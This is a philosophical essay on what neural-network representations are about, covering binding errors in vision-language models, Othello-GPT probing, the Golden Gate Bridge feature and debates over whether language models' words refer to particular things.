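Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, often make this kind of mistake. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) describes how a model may mistake a red circle and a blue square for a blue circle and a red square. Every property the model reports is in the image, so checking the features alone would reveal no error. Psychologists call this an illusory conjunction when it happens to people. The paper distinguishes it from reporting an object that isn't there, getting a position wrong, and mixing up parts or roles.

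Huang and colleagues describe two experiments by other researchers. In one, a model's descriptions got steadily worse as more of the objects in a scene shared features. In the other, a model looking at a grid of patterns wrongly reported "a triangle with an X inside" by combining parts of two neighbouring patterns. Cutting the grid into separate images greatly reduced such errors, which suggests that the model had trouble distinguishing one location from another.

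Two papers from 2026 attribute these errors to overlap between representations. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* reports that when a model has to find a green T among other coloured shapes, it attends mainly to distractors that share a feature with the target. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* assigns a direction in the activations to each colour and to each combination of colour and shape, and finds that the similarity between directions accounts for patterns in the mistakes. A model with variables could still make these mistakes by retrieving the wrong item when two representations are similar, so the results don't show that the models lack variables.

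*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports more direct evidence of tags. In the models it describes, some components compute an object's "position ID", and others use that ID to retrieve the object's features. The ID depends on the object's location, not its appearance, so it resembles a variable in that respect. But the ID may also represent the location, in which case the content would be closer to "red and a ball here, yellow and a square there".

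It's hard to tell from a still image whether a tag belongs to an object or to its place, because each object usually has its own place. Researchers could use a video in which a red ball and a yellow square change places. They would record the ball's tag before the move and insert it afterwards, at the step where the model looks up a colour. If the model answers "red", the tag has followed the ball, as a variable should. If it answers "yellow", the tag belongs to the place where the ball used to be.

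## Which particular thing, if any, a network's representation is about

If the tag in that video follows the ball, the network has something that works like the "x" in Evans's formula. But a variable needs a value, and the tag doesn't supply one, because it would be the same if the red ball's twin had been in the video. For Anna's state, the source object supplied the value. For a network, it is less obvious what does, because engineers usually train it on pictures of some things and other people then use it on different things.

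### Three bulls

Suppose an engineer trains a network on thousands of photographs taken at a farm gate. The farmer has labelled each one according to whether it shows his bull, Hector, and the network develops a feature that is active when a photograph shows Hector. A second farmer buys the camera and the network and installs them at her own gate to get a message whenever her bull, Bruno, gets out. Bruno and a neighbour's bull, Rex, both look exactly like Hector. One morning Rex wanders up to her gate, the feature becomes active, and she gets the message "Bruno is out".

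Each bull has some claim to be the one the feature's state is about. Rex is in front of the camera, the training data came from Hector, and Bruno is the one the farmer uses the system to track.

By Evans's definition the state is of Rex, since he was the input. If its content is "x is a brown bull and x is at the gate", Rex satisfies that content and the state is accurate. The message is still wrong, because Bruno is in the barn. The system is there to keep track of Bruno, but that purpose seems to determine only which bull the *message* has to fit, not whether the state is accurate. The farmer could sell Bruno, buy another lookalike called Otto and change the name in the message, and it would be surprising if this changed the content of a pattern of numbers in a box on the gatepost.

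I doubt that the feature represents Hector, although he explains why it responds to bulls of a certain appearance. The argument that it does represent him rests on theories like Shea's, which derive content from learning. The first farmer labelled a photograph "Hector" because it showed Hector, which would mean that the feature has been wrong ever since the move. But if that farm had kept Bruno instead, and the farmer had labelled photographs of him in the same way, every weight in the network could have been the same. The argument would be stronger if the training photographs had included a lookalike labelled "not Hector", because training would then have penalised the network for confusing the two, and it might have learned to look for a scar.

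The standard for success can also change while the system stays in the same place. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A language model that hasn't been retrained still answers "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people are likely to write next.

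### A game without a board

Unlike a camera, which always has something in front of it, Othello-GPT has only ever received text. Kenneth Li and others trained this small language model on millions of transcripts of Othello, a game in which a player may place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Yetman reports that the transcripts were lists of moves such as "A4, E6, B3", with no information about the board or the rules. At its best, the model continued games with a legal move 99.99% of the time. When trained on data that lacked a quarter of the possible games, it still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time in ordinary games, so it can't simply have been looking up sequences it had seen.

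Li's group also trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations. Probes that only added up weighted activations did badly, but slightly more complicated ones were right about nearly every square. When the researchers changed the activations so that a probe read one disc as having the other colour, the model's moves changed to fit the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

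Later work revised this account in two ways. Neel Nanda and others found in 2023 that the simplest probes do very well when the squares are labelled "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. The content of a feature for the square d3 is therefore more like Mine(d3) than Black(d3). In 2025 Keyon Vafa and others trained a similar model further, to output whole boards. When it got a board wrong, the wrong board often allowed the same next moves as the right one. The model may therefore represent only as much of the board as it needs to find a legal move.

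We can write what it represents as a list of predicates on positions:

Mine(d3) ∧ Yours(e4) ∧ Empty(c3)

But no physical board plays the role of ball A here, because a computer program generated most of the games by choosing legal moves at random, and nobody put a disc on d3. The representation can still be wrong. The moves so far and the rules of Othello determine whose disc is on d3, and "Mine(d3)" is accurate if and only if it agrees with them. If two pairs of people in different cafés have played the same moves, both boards are in this position. We needn't ask which board the model's state is about, because a position is just an arrangement of discs.

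Which particular board the representation is about matters again once someone uses the model to follow a real game. Suppose a player's sleeve knocks the disc off d3 and nobody notices. "Mine(d3)" is still true of the position that the transcript determines, but it is false of the board on the table. Whether this counts as an error depends on which of the two the representation is supposed to describe, and in this case the user has chosen that.

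Othello-GPT is a natural example for accounts that base content on *structural correspondence*, a mapping from one set of things to another that preserves a pattern of relations. The best-known case is the cells in a rat's brain that respond to particular places. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the relations among the cells match those among the places. Some models of how rats plan a route rely on this match.

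Such correspondences are easy to find. Williams imagines that, by chance, distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog does not represent the asteroids, so Williams requires the system to *exploit* the correspondence. The relations between its inner states must affect its later processing, and its success must depend on how close the correspondence is.

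The interventions on Othello-GPT are evidence that it meets the first requirement. The second is harder to apply because the activations might correspond to patterns in the text, and to the board only as a result. For geography, Williams proposes an experiment to decide between these explanations. Researchers would push a model's activations towards the real relations between countries and capitals, then towards the statistics of which words occur together, and see which change improved its answers more. The two differ because "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Improvement would mean more probable answers for a model that has only learned to predict text, and more accurate answers for one trained on human judgements of truth. Experimenters have so far done only half of this. One group found that pushing activations away from a city's correct latitude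 and longitude made the model worse at naming the city's country, but they did not test the statistics of words.

In random games of Othello, the two readings differ much less, because the moves that can come next are exactly the ones the position allows. They still differ when two positions allow the same next moves, and in those cases Vafa's result favours the thinner reading, that the model represents what may come next.

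Even when a network exploits a structure, that structure can't determine which particular thing a representation is about. Yetman describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave a language model sixty examples of colour names paired with numerical colour codes, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they had shuffled the pairs at random. When they instead rearranged the pairs so that every code had the wrong name but the relations between the colours stayed the same, the model scored 36%, so it could use the pattern just as well when the codes stood for different colours. Likewise, a perfect map of Paris would also be a perfect map of an exact copy of Paris. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, conclude that structure can help to give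 a representation its content, but only together with causes and history.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

Some features nevertheless seem to stand for one thing in particular. In 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that one unit in the sparse auto-encoder it had applied to Claude 3 Sonnet responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. The unit responded to the photographs even though the researchers had trained the auto-encoder only on text. When they held the unit's activation at ten times its usual maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

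Suppose someone builds a perfect replica of the bridge over another strait and shows Claude a photograph of it. If the photograph matches one of the original pixel for pixel, the unit has to respond in the same way. The unit may have a general content, such as "x is a long red suspension bridge with two towers", which both bridges satisfy. It could also represent only the original, even though the replica can activate it. Similarly, someone who sees Maria's identical twin may think "there's Maria", and that thought is about Maria, though it is false.

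The best evidence for the singular reading is that the unit responds to the bridge's name as well as to photographs of it. The name in Japanese doesn't look like a bridge, and the obvious thing it has in common with a photograph is the bridge itself. A defender of general content can reply that the unit represents a richer description, perhaps "x is a red suspension bridge in San Francisco that people call the Golden Gate Bridge", which would explain why it responds to names. But the replica isn't in San Francisco, so the unit would then be wrong about it on both readings, and the replica couldn't separate them. To do that, we would need a duplicate of the whole city, including its inhabitants and what they call things.

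A particular thing can also be part of a content through a predicate. "x is the Golden Gate Bridge" is an open sentence, although only one object satisfies it. When Claude receives the photograph of the replica, the replica is the value of "x", because it was in front of the lens, and the open sentence is false of it. The state is then *of* the replica and wrongly presents it as the Golden Gate Bridge. This reading also fits what Claude wrote when the researchers held the unit at a high value, although one strange conversation is weak evidence. Claude applied "is the Golden Gate Bridge" to itself, as one applies any other predicate. The reading keeps the source object out of the content, as Evans wanted, and still allows the content to mention a bridge. But it doesn't explain why the predicate is "is the Golden Gate Bridge" and not "is just like the Golden Gate Bridge".

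Later work found features that indicate only whether a name is familiar. Javier Ferrando and others reported in 2024 that some directions in Google's Gemma models are active for the names of films, songs, cities and basketball players that the model has facts about, and that others are active for names it doesn't recognise. By changing these activations, they could make a model decline to answer questions about a familiar name or invent facts about an unfamiliar one. "x is familiar" is true of many people and doesn't pick out any one of them. When a model gives a fluent biography for a made-up name, the result resembles the photograph in which a light leak looked like a ball, since neither has an object.

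### Peano, the ants and Izzy

If the feature does stand for one bridge, the reason presumably involves the name "Golden Gate Bridge" and the people who have used it. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) defends an argument of this sort. In its example, ants at a picnic leave a trail that happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence to a friend after reading one line about Peano. Gödel actually proved this. The ants have said nothing, whereas Luke has said something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel and he couldn't tell the two men apart. He can do this because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

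Sceptics about language models argue that a model receives only strings of symbols, and that the shape of a string doesn't determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen accept the point about shapes. But people had already used the strings in the training data to refer to things, whether or not the model has access to that fact. In their view, whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to our linguistic community. They don't claim to settle whether it does, but they think the ordinary way models converse makes them look more like Luke than like the ants.

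Intuitions about invented cases conflict. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller described an octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages and starts replying in place of one of the correspondents. It has never encountered a coconut, and many people feel that it can't mean anything by "coconut". Mandelkern and Linzen describe Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen that shows text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. If he writes "Get me out of here!", people will take him to mean it, and they will probably also accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano. Izzy has no better contact with the world than the octopus does, but readers may be crediting him with intentions only because he is human.

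This matters because one might think that a word refers only if the speaker intends to use it as her community does. As Mandelkern and Linzen point out, children manage this without any thoughts about reference, so the intention can't be very sophisticated. Gary Ostertag has argued that language models lack it anyway. Other philosophers whom they discuss divide differently:

- Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in a 2021 book, hold that the words of AI systems refer, but that existing theories of reference are too centred on human beings to show it.
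- Patrick Butlin thinks the words of chatbots refer and those of bare language models don't.
- Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald deny that models belong to our community, but think their words refer because the models are sensitive to whether their data are intelligible.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's inner states, as well as its words, can be about things in the world. One condition is a connection to those things, which can run through testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and can think about it only because others have told them about it, and a language model is one more link in this chain of testimony. The second condition is that the states have a function that makes it possible for them to be wrong about the world. Training to predict the next word doesn't give them such a function, but many developers train their models further on the judgements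 of human reviewers, who are supposed to prefer truthful answers. An answer that doesn't fit the facts then fails at something the model has learned to do. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a few worked examples in a user's prompt can also set such a standard for the rest of the conversation.

I think the second condition contributes less to reference to *particular* things than to truth in general. Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet that looks just like this one. If Twin Earth had its own Peano, and its own reviewers who preferred truthful answers about him, they would reward exactly the same strings of letters as reviewers here and produce exactly the same model. If the model here has states about our Peano, that is because the reviewers' word "Peano" already referred to him through the history of the name. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), which takes up Coelho Mollo and Millière's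 account, separates the connection between a model's states and things outside it from the relations among its representations. Human feedback can improve the relations among representations without affecting which Peano the model's states are connected to.

### Referring without thinking

Both arguments therefore rely on causal history alone to choose between twins. Evans agreed with Kripke that a speaker can use a name to refer to someone just because of where the name came from, so he could allow that a model's "Peano" refers to Peano. He would also have no reason to deny that an activation is of whatever was the input to the process that produced it. But he would reject the step from either claim to the conclusion that the model thinks *about* Peano. That step needs the photograph model, which he would reject because Russell's Principle requires a thinker to be able to single Peano out.

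Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer, and set aside whether the model itself does. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that having states grounded in the world is probably not enough for understanding or knowledge. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) presses them on this, and contrasts their position with John Searle's view that understanding also requires being aware that one understands. Evans's requirement lies somewhere between the two, because it calls for the ability to single something out but not for awareness of having that ability.

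Luke fails Evans's test, since the only description he has for Peano fits Gödel. A language model may do better, because it can produce many descriptions that fit only Peano, and Evans accepts knowledge of such a description as one way to single a person out. But the descriptions consist of more words, such as "Turin" and "arithmetic". If these words are connected only to other words, the model has no more singled out our Peano than the one on Twin Earth. If history has already connected them to the world, the model has a set of true descriptions, and it is not clear what else Evans could require except that the model really *knows* them. Anyone who agrees with Sainsbury about the students who have just learned the name "Hume" will think that Evans asked for too much and that Luke can already think about Peano. But Sainsbury's argument relies on the students' intentions about Hume, so it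 applies to a language model only if the model has intentions too.

### Where the comparison with seeing breaks down

When Anna sees ball A, light from the ball reaches her eyes. Words are much less closely connected to the things they refer to. As Williams notes, people constantly talk about what is absent, past, possible or fictional, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is nearby. Adding camera data doesn't by itself remove this difficulty. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict how these recordings continue. The network's data would be as rich as human experience, but they would still be records of people's dealings with the world rather than the network's own.

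Anna can also correct her mistakes. If she isn't sure which ball she is looking at, she can walk round it or watch it as it rolls. If the camera at the gate had a motor, it could do a little of this by turning to follow Rex. A model that only continues text can at most ask a question.

Researchers can also give a network a state that its current input did not produce. Jack Merullo and others took the vector that a language model adds when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it during a run about China. This often made "Beijing" the answer or moved it up the model's ranking, though 37% of the time it had no effect. The vector seems to work like the open sentence "y is the capital of x", with the value of "x" supplied by the run it is now in. Under Evans's definition, we would look for the vector's source object in the Poland run, which is the wrong place to check the answer about China.

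Even without any intervention, a model's state usually has two histories, one through its input and one through its training, and these can trace back to different things. Suppose a user writes that her neighbour, Mr Peano, has hurt his back, and asks what he should do. The message introduces the neighbour, but most of what the model has learned to associate with the name comes from texts about the mathematician. If the model replies that Peano died in 1932, we could say either that it has made a false claim about the neighbour or that it has made a true claim about the wrong man. This case has the same structure as that of the bulls, with the neighbour in Rex's place and the mathematician in Hector's. Anna's past also affects how she sees ball A, but the balls she saw as a child are not candidates for the ball she is seeing now.
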